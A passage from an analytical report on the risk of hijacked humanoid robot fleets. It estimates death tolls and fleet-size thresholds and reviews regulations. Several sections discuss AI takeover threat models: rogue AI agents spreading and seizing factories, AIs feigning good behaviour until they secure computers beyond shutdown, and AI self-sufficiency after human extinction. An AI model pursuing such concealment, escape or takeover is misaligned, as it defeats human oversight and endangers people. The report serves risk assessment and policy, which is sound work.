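The paper says the million people who live or work near the port would be at direct risk, but it offers no casualty model. Its "catastrophic" column starts at several mass-casualty events, which could mean only a few thousand deaths, far fewer than a global catastrophe as defined here. The paper suggests that the threat could extend to all of humanity, but it doesn't set out the steps that would lead there. Its argument therefore supports a risk of mass-casualty events much better than a risk of civilization-scale harm.

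A related RAND exercise includes a death toll, but the organisers invented it for the scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four sessions in which officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's security advisers. At the start, the players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

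Many players thought an effective response might then be nearly impossible. They didn't know which machines to switch off first, or whether the government could do it. They also needed to know who was attacking, because an attack by China would call for military preparations against China, while an attack by a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China. The exercise suggests that a government might lose days to uncertainty, and a hijacked fleet that could recharge would keep moving during that time. It can't show how much harm an AI could do, because the organisers decided that in advance.

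### Hundreds of millions of minds

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, makes a broader argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He thinks AIs no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together.

The numbers come from the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computers that trained it could then provide

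10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, so their numbers could grow into the billions.

Karnofsky argues that AIs without bodies could still recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, or get unsuspecting people to build robots with hidden access for the AIs. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. People could unplug the servers, but he expects the AIs to behave well until they have secured computers out of reach, perhaps in property rented by their human allies.

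All this depends on the AIs sharing a goal and coordinating against people. Cold Takes assumes they do and leaves the reasons for later posts. Its argument is also mainly about work that AIs can do on computers, such as hacking, research, trading and persuasion. Makers have shipped roughly 57,000 humanoids, so there would be about 5,000 of Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies for every humanoid. Once one capable AI is controlling a robot, thousands more copies would add very little to the harm that robot could do.

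### How well AI controls robots now

General-purpose language models have recently become good at controlling robots. In the index of robot-control systems in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), they hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. The index measures the odds that the best system would outscore a reference model from October 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks and are now about 100 to 1.

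The best language model still fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks in a leading test on real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. Playground calculates that the success rate would reach about nine in ten if the pace since September continued for a year. At the slower two-year pace, it would reach about a quarter. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, so the actual rate could easily fall between the two.

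Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports how well language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, one of the humanoids that researchers have hijacked. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new rooms. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

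The models were much better at navigation than at housework. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, but across all the models only five dishes in 90 attempts ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. A hijacker would need navigation more than household skills, but the goals in the test were stationary, and people would move away.

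Moving targets seem to be much harder. When Anthropic tested Claude on a robot dog, it could get the robot behind a beach ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it controlled the ball poorly. With some practice, people steering the robot by hand learned to nudge the ball home by watching where it went and correcting each push. Newer models may do better, but a person running away is less predictable than a ball.

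Real robots also make it harder for a model to correct its mistakes. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports trials of an earlier OpenAI model on 12 benchmarks and eight real robot set-ups. Allowing the model ten times as many steps roughly tripled its success on one difficult benchmark, because it could detect a failure and try again. Retrying worked less well on real robots, where safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in time restricted the number of attempts. The model also took so long to choose an action that the scene could have changed by the time the robot moved.

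Playground's figures imply that one attempt at a hard task takes about three minutes, long enough for an ordinary walker to cover about 250 metres. The computing cost works out at about $230 an hour per robot, so controlling the 25,000 exposed robots in the earlier 2030 estimate would cost nearly $6 million an hour at today's prices. An AI using stolen computing power wouldn't pay this, but it would still need enough computers to control the robots.

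It is cheaper to have a large model choose the goals while a smaller, faster program moves the limbs. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that this combination outperformed the large model alone, though frequent supervision by the large model was expensive. The approach also worked with a program that kept a humanoid walking.

Robot makers' own models are improving too. Figure AI says its humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A hijacker who captured such a robot might be able to use the skills it already had, though the trials involved chores such as folding towels and making beds.

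Poor understanding of a scene would hamper a hostile AI, but it can also make a well-meaning one dangerous. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared how five Claude models behaved in written scenarios and when controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in the written scenarios, but they often misread their surroundings when controlling the robot. One small model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these are not real-world rates. Still, similar mistakes by a widely used model could injure people in many homes without any hijacker.

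### What AI control changes and what it doesn't

An AI could affect every part of the estimate of direct harm, but it would run into a physical limit each time.

| Part of the estimate | What a capable AI might change | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet size, N | Take over several makes at once | The number of robots in the world |
| Share captured, c | Infect robots quietly over months | Robots that are switched off stay still |
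| Share exposed, e | Choose the busiest hour | Where most owners keep their robots |
| Deaths per exposed robot, k | Find people and coordinate robots | Strength, weight and top speed |
| Harm window | Replace human drivers and resist shutdown | Batteries, chargers and breakdowns |

Control by a capable AI would probably change coordination the most. Makris could drive only one Yarbo mower at a time, but an AI could drive every robot at once. It could also react faster than the robots' owners, though not yet fast enough to control every movement directly.

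A robot fleet controlled by an AI instead of a human operator may still need a network. The most capable models run in data centres, so cutting a robot's link would separate it from the AI. Only a model running on the robot itself would avoid this, which is why Vermeer and colleagues emphasise onboard computing so heavily. A humanoid's computer almost certainly can't run today's largest models, but it might run a smaller one good enough to follow a plan.

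A deliberately pessimistic calculation shows how far AI control could raise the direct toll by 2030. Suppose makers ship as many humanoids as the highest forecast expects, about 2.4 million in total, and an AI breaks into every make at once. It captures 90% of them at an hour when 40% are near people, and each exposed robot kills 0.1 people on average, the severe value used earlier. Then

D = 2,400,000 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 ≈ 86,000

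This is more than 30 times the severe estimate for a single maker's fleet. If AI control also made each robot ten times deadlier, so that every exposed robot killed one person, the toll would be about 860,000. Adding every vehicle registered in the United States, at Consumer Watchdog's higher death rate, would raise the toll to about 1.2 million. For the humanoids alone to kill ten million people, each exposed robot would have to kill about 12 people, probably most of them within the few hours that one charge lasts.

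These losses would be horrifying, but the total stays below the threshold for a global catastrophe, even though the inputs are guesses that all lean toward more harm. AI control alone therefore can't make today's or 2030's humanoids a direct threat to civilization. Harm on that scale would have to come from indirect effects, weapons, or much larger fleets.

### How hard would extinction be?

Vermeer also led a RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction, and explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They examined only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to.

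*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report, examines nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change as threats to human survival, but not robots. It concludes that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon. Engineered pandemics are a plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and an AI would have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change would not be enough to cause extinction, although industrial gases much more potent than carbon dioxide might make the whole planet uninhabitable.

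The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but they could not rule it out. An AI would need all four of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people.

Robots could help most with the last of these, because someone or something would have to maintain the machines while society collapsed. They could also reduce the AI's need for human helpers, but a hijacked fleet that runs down in a few hours would do neither.

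The study is weaker evidence about civilization-scale harm because it deliberately excluded catastrophes and collapses that left survivors. The hardest obstacle it identified to human extinction was reaching the last isolated communities, which an attacker could ignore if it only wanted to wreck the world's economy and institutions.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about threats to humanity, disputes the study's starting point. Its *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that people would first lose control to an AI, which would then have as long as it liked to carry out its plans and could get some people to act against others. This is a good reply to the claim that survivors could hold out in remote places. But it assumes that the AI has already taken control and can keep it, and robots that stop after four hours don't explain how that would happen.

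### Would such an AI need robots?

An AI that could hijack most of the world's robots, hide its plans and defeat attempts to stop it would probably have more destructive options than the robots. In that case, the robots would add only the harm that the AI couldn't cause without them, which might be small if it could already cause a catastrophe by other means.

Axios' September 2026 overview, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure and the seizure of power, but not robots. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's view that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

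The objection is weaker for a moderately capable AI. If an AI were very good at finding software flaws but couldn't design a weapon or outwit governments, a robot fleet might be the most harmful tool available to it. The estimates of direct deaths would then apply, so the AI could cause mass casualties but not end civilization.

Robots could also matter as workers. The forum essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could kill everyone without robots but would then lose the people who keep its power on. To rule a world without humans, it would need humanoids to operate machinery built for people, and those robots would have to build more robots. The essay estimates that this would take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty.

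The one-year estimate is a guess, and it looks very short for an industry that would have to grow to the size of the world economy. The essay also concedes that people might notice the construction and attack it before it was finished. But its main point agrees with RAND's fourth requirement. For an AI that wanted to outlast humanity, the number of robots that could mine, build and repair would matter more than the number that could hurt people.

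### When could AI manage without people?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, calls this milestone self-sufficient AI. In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines it as AI systems and supporting chips, factories, power stations and robots that could together keep making copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

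Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra debated their reasons.

Cotra and Lee disagree about what is holding back today's humanoids. Cotra thinks the main problem is their AI, and that better AI could quickly make the robots that factories already produce useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from ready. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing.

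Lee's other main reason for doubt is upkeep. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two and needs repair after a few days. He also points to Starship's pavement delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years ago but still haven't spread everywhere as he expected. Once someone builds a humanoid with all of a person's abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

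Lee's third reason is tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on much of that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

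Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI civilization would need for jobs that machines couldn't do. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, but she can imagine the number falling to thousands. A few thousand people might help willingly, or an AI might coerce them. Lee thinks the number would stay far higher because the last 1% of the work is scattered around the world. For example, if a vital mineral comes from one mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

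Events since the interview support Cotra on some points and Lee on others. Playground's results suggest that robot brains are improving very fast, as Cotra expected. Lee said he would change his mind if humanoids became more numerous, capable, cheap and repairable sooner than he expected. Shipments have risen sharply and prices have fallen, but there is still little public evidence on how often the robots break down or what repairs cost. Humanoids have also hardly begun to replace the workers who keep AI running.

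### Why repair matters so much

If robots could repair each other, breakdowns would no longer wear down a hijacked fleet. On average, the share of robots in working order would settle at

share working = M ÷ (M + R)

where M is the average time between breakdowns and R is the average time needed for a repair. If M were 100 hours and R were 10 hours, about 91% of the robots would be working at any moment, for as long as power and spare parts lasted. Without repairs, only about a fifth would still be working after a week.

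But a fleet of 500,000 robots with those values would need about 110,000 repairs a day. Each might require a new motor, hand or battery, which a factory would have to make and a vehicle would have to deliver. The fleet would also need working chargers and power stations. Robots that could meet all these needs themselves would amount to an independent economy, and the harm window would no longer depend on batteries.

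In a later post, Planned Obsolescence divides the path to that point into three stages, and the same stages apply to any industry:

- Adequacy is when machines could just about keep an industry going without people.
- Parity is when losing the AI would slow the industry more than losing the people would.
- Supremacy is when the industry would run better without people.

Cotra expects AI to pass all three stages in AI research before it does so in producing chips, power and robots. She thinks the main task after that would be to deploy AI widely enough and build enough machines for it to control. At supremacy in production, every country would depend on a fully automated military. AI systems would already be running the robot fleet, so they would hardly need to hijack it, and they could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

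Civilization-scale harm could come before AI is self-sufficient, since an AI needs self-sufficiency only if it intends to survive without people. A hostile state might use AI to do lasting damage to an enemy, and an AI that didn't care about its own survival might do such damage itself. Cotra also thinks AI could take over and keep people alive to do the maintenance. In each case, the attacker would need to cause harm that continued after the robots stopped, such as a long loss of power or food. That risk grows as societies rely more on robots to run and repair the systems that supply them.

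## At what deployment levels would the answer change?

A fleet of a few hundred thousand humanoids could plausibly kill a thousand people, and one maker could have that many by about 2030. Killing ten million would take billions of robots like today's, or a smaller number of far more dangerous ones. These estimates come from rearranging the formula for direct deaths to give the fleet needed for a chosen toll:

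N = D ÷ (c × e × k)

As in the earlier 2030 estimate, suppose an attacker captures half of the fleet (c = 0.5) and a tenth of the captured robots are exposed (e = 0.1). Then one in 20 robots in the fleet could hurt someone.

| Deaths per exposed robot, k | Fleet needed for a thousand deaths | Fleet needed for ten million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 million | 200 billion |
| 0.01 | 2 million | 20 billion |
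| 0.1 | 200,000 | 2 billion |
| 1 | 20,000 | 200 million |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20 million |

Every robot in the fleet has to share the flaw, so a world total of 200,000 humanoids from many makers would not be enough. The plausible range for k today is 0.001 to 0.1, and the lower half is more likely. AgiBot's fleet of about 20,000 would need a k of 1, ten times the top of that range, to kill a thousand people.

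### What a much deadlier robot would have to do

In the severe case that gives k = 0.1, 60% of exposed robots hit one person each, and about one in six of those people dies. At that death rate, a robot would have to hit about six people to kill one and more than 60 to kill ten. To hit 60 people on a four-hour battery charge, it would have to hit a new person every four minutes, long after most people nearby had run away.

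Even if every blow were fatal, a robot would have to get to ten people to reach k = 10. The average household worldwide has three or four members, so a home robot would have to get into other homes, open doors, find people who were hiding and keep going after the police arrived. No humanoid on sale seems close to being able to do this. Weapons would make it easier, but these estimates exclude armed robots.

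A robot could also raise k by lasting longer. If r is the number of people an exposed robot kills per hour and W is the harm window in hours, then

k = r × W

A k of 0.1 over four hours means r is 0.025 per hour. At that rate, k would reach 1 after 40 hours and 10 after 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. The rate would fall as people learned to stay away, so reaching those values would take longer. The robot would also need a person or another robot to keep it charged and working.

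### When could one fleet be large enough?

The longer-range forecasts differ widely. The Swiss bank UBS gives a low estimate of two million humanoids in 2035 and over 300 million in 2050, according to *World to Have 300 Million Humanoid Robots by 2050, UBS Report Says* (Zhang, 2025). Morgan Stanley expects 13 million in 2035, according to OODA Loop, and more than a billion in 2050, according to Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids*.

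The highest figures come from *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger. In its optimistic scenario, makers sell 3 million humanoids in 2030, 60 million in 2040 and 200 million in 2050. The high column below assumes that sales grow steadily between those dates and that robots last ten years. The other 2030 figures come from Smart Analytics Global and Bank of America. For 2040, the low figure assumes steady growth between the two dates UBS gives, and the middle figure is the sum of Berg Insight's forecast shipments.

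| Year | Low | Middle | High | People per robot (middle) | Largest fleet at a 30% share (middle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.1 million | 2.4 million | 5 million | 3,600 | 720,000 |
| 2035 | 2 million | 13 million | 80 million | 680 | 3.9 million |
| 2040 | 11 million | 67 million | 300 million | 140 | 20 million |
| 2050 | 300 million | 1 billion | 1.3 billion | 10 | 300 million |

If k is 0.1, a thousand deaths would require a fleet of 200,000 robots. The largest fleet could pass that size between mid-2028 and early 2030, assuming the top maker keeps between 29% and 43% of the market. If k is 0.01, the fleet would have to reach 2 million, which would happen around 2033 on the middle forecast.

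A global catastrophe is much further away. With k at 0.1, it would take two billion hijacked humanoids, twice as many as Morgan Stanley expects to exist in 2050. Recorded Future cites a Bank of America estimate of up to three billion humanoids in 2060, but even at three billion, one flaw would have to affect two-thirds of them. If k were 1, a maker with a fifth of the humanoids Morgan Stanley expects in 2050 would have enough. If k were 10, a large enough fleet could exist around 2040.

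Robots would also be much more common in everyday life by then. Morgan Stanley expects 302 million humanoids in China and 78 million in the United States in 2050, roughly one for every four or five people in each country. Morgan Stanley's older *Could AI Robots Help Fill the Labor Gap?* forecast 8 million in the United States in 2040, or about one for every 45 people.

The low column is probably too low. If makers ship 500,000 humanoids in 2030, as Smart Analytics Global expects, the world would pass UBS's 2035 figure during 2032 even if annual shipments stopped growing. UBS also expected demand for only 30,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Tiger Brokers' *UBS Predicts Humanoid Robot Demand to Reach 30,000 Units by 2026*. But makers shipped more than 38,000 in nine months, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

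There is also some reason to doubt the high column. Roland Berger describes today's deployments as "measured in dozens rather than thousands", although its own figures show about 16,000 humanoids built in 2025. Presumably it counts only robots that do useful work. Going from dozens of these to millions of sales a year by 2030 would be extraordinary, and Roland Berger makes money by advising companies that want to enter the market.

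Market share is just as uncertain as total sales. Roland Berger counts 106 start-ups and 23 established companies developing humanoids, so the leading maker's share could fall far. If it fell to 10%, the largest fleet in 2030 would be 240,000 robots on the middle forecast, which would still be enough to cause a thousand deaths if k were 0.1.

One successful factory could bring the date forward. Tiger Brokers reports that Tesla plans a production line able to make a million Optimus humanoids a year, starting by the end of 2026. At full capacity, the line would make 200,000 robots in about ten weeks. But Tesla fell far short of its 2025 target, so the plan is weak evidence of what the factory will produce.

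### Conditions that matter as much as numbers

Changes in how robots work and where people use them could move the thresholds as much as decades of sales growth. The next table sets k at 0.1 and varies the other assumptions. With k at 0.01, every fleet in it would have to be ten times larger.

| Illustrative change | Fleet for a thousand deaths | Fleet for ten million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 2 billion |
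| Separate keys cut the captured share to 5% | 2 million | 20 billion |
| Robots live in homes, and 70% are near someone | 29,000 | 290 million |
| Run time rises from 4 to 16 hours, and deaths rise in proportion | 50,000 | 500 million |
| Home robots also run for 16 hours | 7,000 | 71 million |

The last two rows overstate the harm, since most people would escape in the first few hours. But they do show how quickly the effects multiply when several changes happen together.

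**A dominant software supplier.** If many makers bought their robots' AI from one company, a single flaw could expose many more robots than any one maker's fleet contains. PAISI's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes a shift towards general-purpose models that turn a plain request, such as "tidy the kitchen", into movement. Companies have raised more than $18.7 billion to build these models. PAISI, a new group seeking donations for its safety work, says dedicated funding for their safety "rounds to zero". If one model controlled 60% of a billion robots in 2050, its fleet would be 600 million, three times the number needed for ten million deaths at k = 1.

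Factories could create a similar weakness. Roland Berger expects automation companies to offer software that directs humanoids from several makers, so an attacker with one stolen account might reach them all. But it also expects export controls and purchasing rules to divide the industry into separate American and Chinese technologies, which would make a worldwide flaw less likely. The best evidence to watch is which makers license the same AI model, update service or fleet software, though few publish this now.

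Even within one make, design affects how many robots a stolen key can unlock. Sabouri contrasts Boston Dynamics' Spot, which has a separate key for each robot, with Unitree models that shared credentials across the fleet. Separate keys would not stop someone who controlled the maker's update servers, so the 5% in the table applies only to attacks that rely on stolen keys.

A robot that runs its AI on board can keep operating after someone cuts its network connection, which raises k, but an attacker still needs some way to reach it first. The most dangerous robots are therefore those that are nearly always online but can also work offline.

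Humanoids seem to be moving toward a combination of on-board AI and remote management. Roland Berger reports that they can already run AI on board, although the computing drains the battery and produces heat. Berg Insight, cited by I-Connect007, expects mobile connections to spread because makers want to monitor robots, update them and manage fleets remotely. Buyers could ask each maker what its robot does when it loses its connection, and test whether it does that.

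**Charging and repair.** Humanoids now run for two to eight hours on a charge, and the industry is aiming for 16 hours by 2028, according to Roland Berger. Longer run times would matter most where people can't leave, such as in a care home at night. Repair is further behind, and advanced robot hands last less than a year in heavy use. That would hardly affect an attack lasting a few days, but it would cripple a fleet that had to keep operating for years. Robots starting to routinely replace each other's hands and batteries without human help would be a serious warning sign.

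Morgan Stanley doesn't expect **robots in most homes** by 2050. It forecasts 80 million household humanoids, fewer than one for every 25 homes in the world. The number is low because it expects about 90% of all humanoids to do industrial and commercial work. One maker would need almost 90% of the household market to reach the 71 million in the table's last row.

A hijacked fleet could be far smaller and still cause a thousand deaths if its robots were in homes. A maker with 29,000 full-size humanoids in family homes might pose as great a danger as one with 200,000 spread across today's mix of workplaces. Sales to households, especially for elderly care, are therefore a better warning sign than total shipments. Semafor reports that Chinese humanoids in the United States are now used almost entirely for entertainment and research.

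**Essential work.** The formula for N leaves out deaths from losing robots that people depend on for food, care or power. About 170,000 people die worldwide on an ordinary day. If losing the robots raised daily deaths by 25%, as the 2003 blackout did in the affected part of the United States, about 42,000 more people would die each day, and the extra deaths would pass ten million in about eight months. That would require people almost everywhere to depend heavily on robots, and a failure that nobody could repair for most of a year.

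An ageing population would make that dependence more likely. Roland Berger cites projections that the working-age population will shrink by 24% in China and 18% in the European Union between 2025 and 2050, which would leave fewer people to take over if the robots stopped. Today's humanoids do little essential work, but Counterpoint Research mentions their use in unstaffed pharmacies. A hospital or warehouse could test its dependence by switching off its robots for a day and seeing which jobs nobody can do.

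### Have officials or researchers set a threshold?

No insurer, standards body or government seems to have published a fleet size above which robots would be too dangerous. The closest thing is the UK government's planned 300 MW threshold for remote control of smart appliances, but it is meant to protect the power grid. About 300,000 humanoid robots charging at once would draw that much power.

Some governments set thresholds for the harm instead. Britain's top risk level starts above 1,000 deaths. To reach that level at k = 0.1, a hijack would need about 200,000 humanoids in Britain alone, or one for every 350 people. California's law on advanced AI sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The milder and severe estimates for today's largest humanoid fleet were 60 and 240 deaths and serious injuries, so both exceed California's threshold. A k of 0.001,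 which is also plausible, would keep the total well below it. The law applies to developers of the most advanced AI models, so a robot maker could have a fleet this large without having to follow it.

RAND's researchers focus on what robots can do rather than how many there are. According to The Sociable, their advice includes building in safety from the start, favouring specialised designs, requiring set levels of security and banning some combinations of features. The threshold table supports this focus, since raising k from 0.1 to 10 cuts the fleet needed for ten million deaths from 2 billion to 20 million. A rule that kept k low could therefore achieve more than a cap on sales, but it would be harder to write because buyers want the same general-purpose abilities that make a humanoid dangerous.

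The thresholds suggest some warning levels that officials could check each year. The levels are judgments.

| What to check | Now | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Largest humanoid fleet behind one flaw | About 20,000 | 200,000 |
| New humanoids that serve the public | About 19% | 50%, which would raise e to about 0.25 |
| Time on one charge | 2–8 hours | 16 hours, or routine self-charging in homes |
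| Independent tests of humanoid blows | None published | A test showing that ordinary blows could often kill |
| Hostile hijacks that move many robots | None known | The first one, even if nobody is hurt |

A first hostile hijack would provide evidence about every factor at once. Recorded Future advises companies to prepare before one happens by working out what it would cost to lose their robots and writing a plan for removing them all in an emergency.

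### Rules that would change a factor

The main US rule of 2026 reduces the number of foreign robots but does little to make the remaining ones secure. On 28 July, the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots. The national security agencies behind the decision warned that hostile parties could "remotely commandeer" such robots or use them to spy on Americans.

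The FCC rule covers humanoids, four-legged robots, warehouse robots and any household robot over 4.4 pounds (2 kg), but not fixed industrial arms or cars, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). To count as American, a robot must be made in a US factory, and more than 65% of its parts cost must come from US-made parts. That threshold rises to 75% in 2029. The Department of War can grant exceptions.

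This should keep N lower in the United States for the Chinese makers that now lead the market. The effect will be gradual because the rule exempts approved models and robots that people already own, according to an FCC (2026) fact sheet. The worldwide effect will probably be small. An analyst in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says the rule will not materially slow China's humanoid development, because China has a large domestic manufacturing base and can export to other countries.

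The rule might even make the largest American fleet bigger. Semafor reports that many US robot makers still rely on Chinese parts or foreign assembly, so some may be unable to sell new models. If only one or two companies could meet the requirements, they could take most of the market, and a flaw in one company's software would then affect more American robots.

The rule also does little to limit c, the share of a fleet that one attacker can capture. Whether a robot passes depends on where it and its parts come from, and Sidley points out that foreign design doesn't disqualify it. American-made humanoids could therefore pass even if every unit had the same password or ran foreign software.

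According to Sidley, the rule would have triggered existing regulations that stop makers of the affected robots from changing the software on already approved models, even to fix a security flaw. The FCC waived this restriction on the same day as the rule, until at least 1 January 2029. If it lets the waiver lapse, hundreds of thousands of older robots might be stuck with known flaws just as the largest fleets approach the warning level.

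The FCC's rule doesn't apply to purchases by the federal government. A defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots from foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). The bill would affect few robots, but some of them might work at sensitive sites.

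The European Union has focused on security itself. Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected products have had to report any flaw that attackers are using, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the flaw and a full notice within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The warning goes to a national response team, which shares it with every EU country where the product is on sale, according to Heaton's *The EU clock that starts on Friday* (2026).

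A 24-hour reporting deadline is too slow to stop a violent hijack that lasts one four-hour battery charge. It could help against an attacker who infects robots quietly over several months, because the first discovery would alert other countries before the robots did any harm. This would reduce c. But makers don't have to report a flaw that nobody has exploited, so the duty probably wouldn't have covered the Shark vacuum flaw during the four months it went unfixed.

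Heaton notes that most of the law's other requirements start in December 2027. They include selling products without known exploitable flaws and providing security updates. If makers comply, shared passwords should become rarer in robots sold in Europe before the largest fleet is likely to reach 200,000 robots. Robots already in use will mostly keep the security they were built with, so those shipped in 2026 and 2027 will still affect c in 2030.
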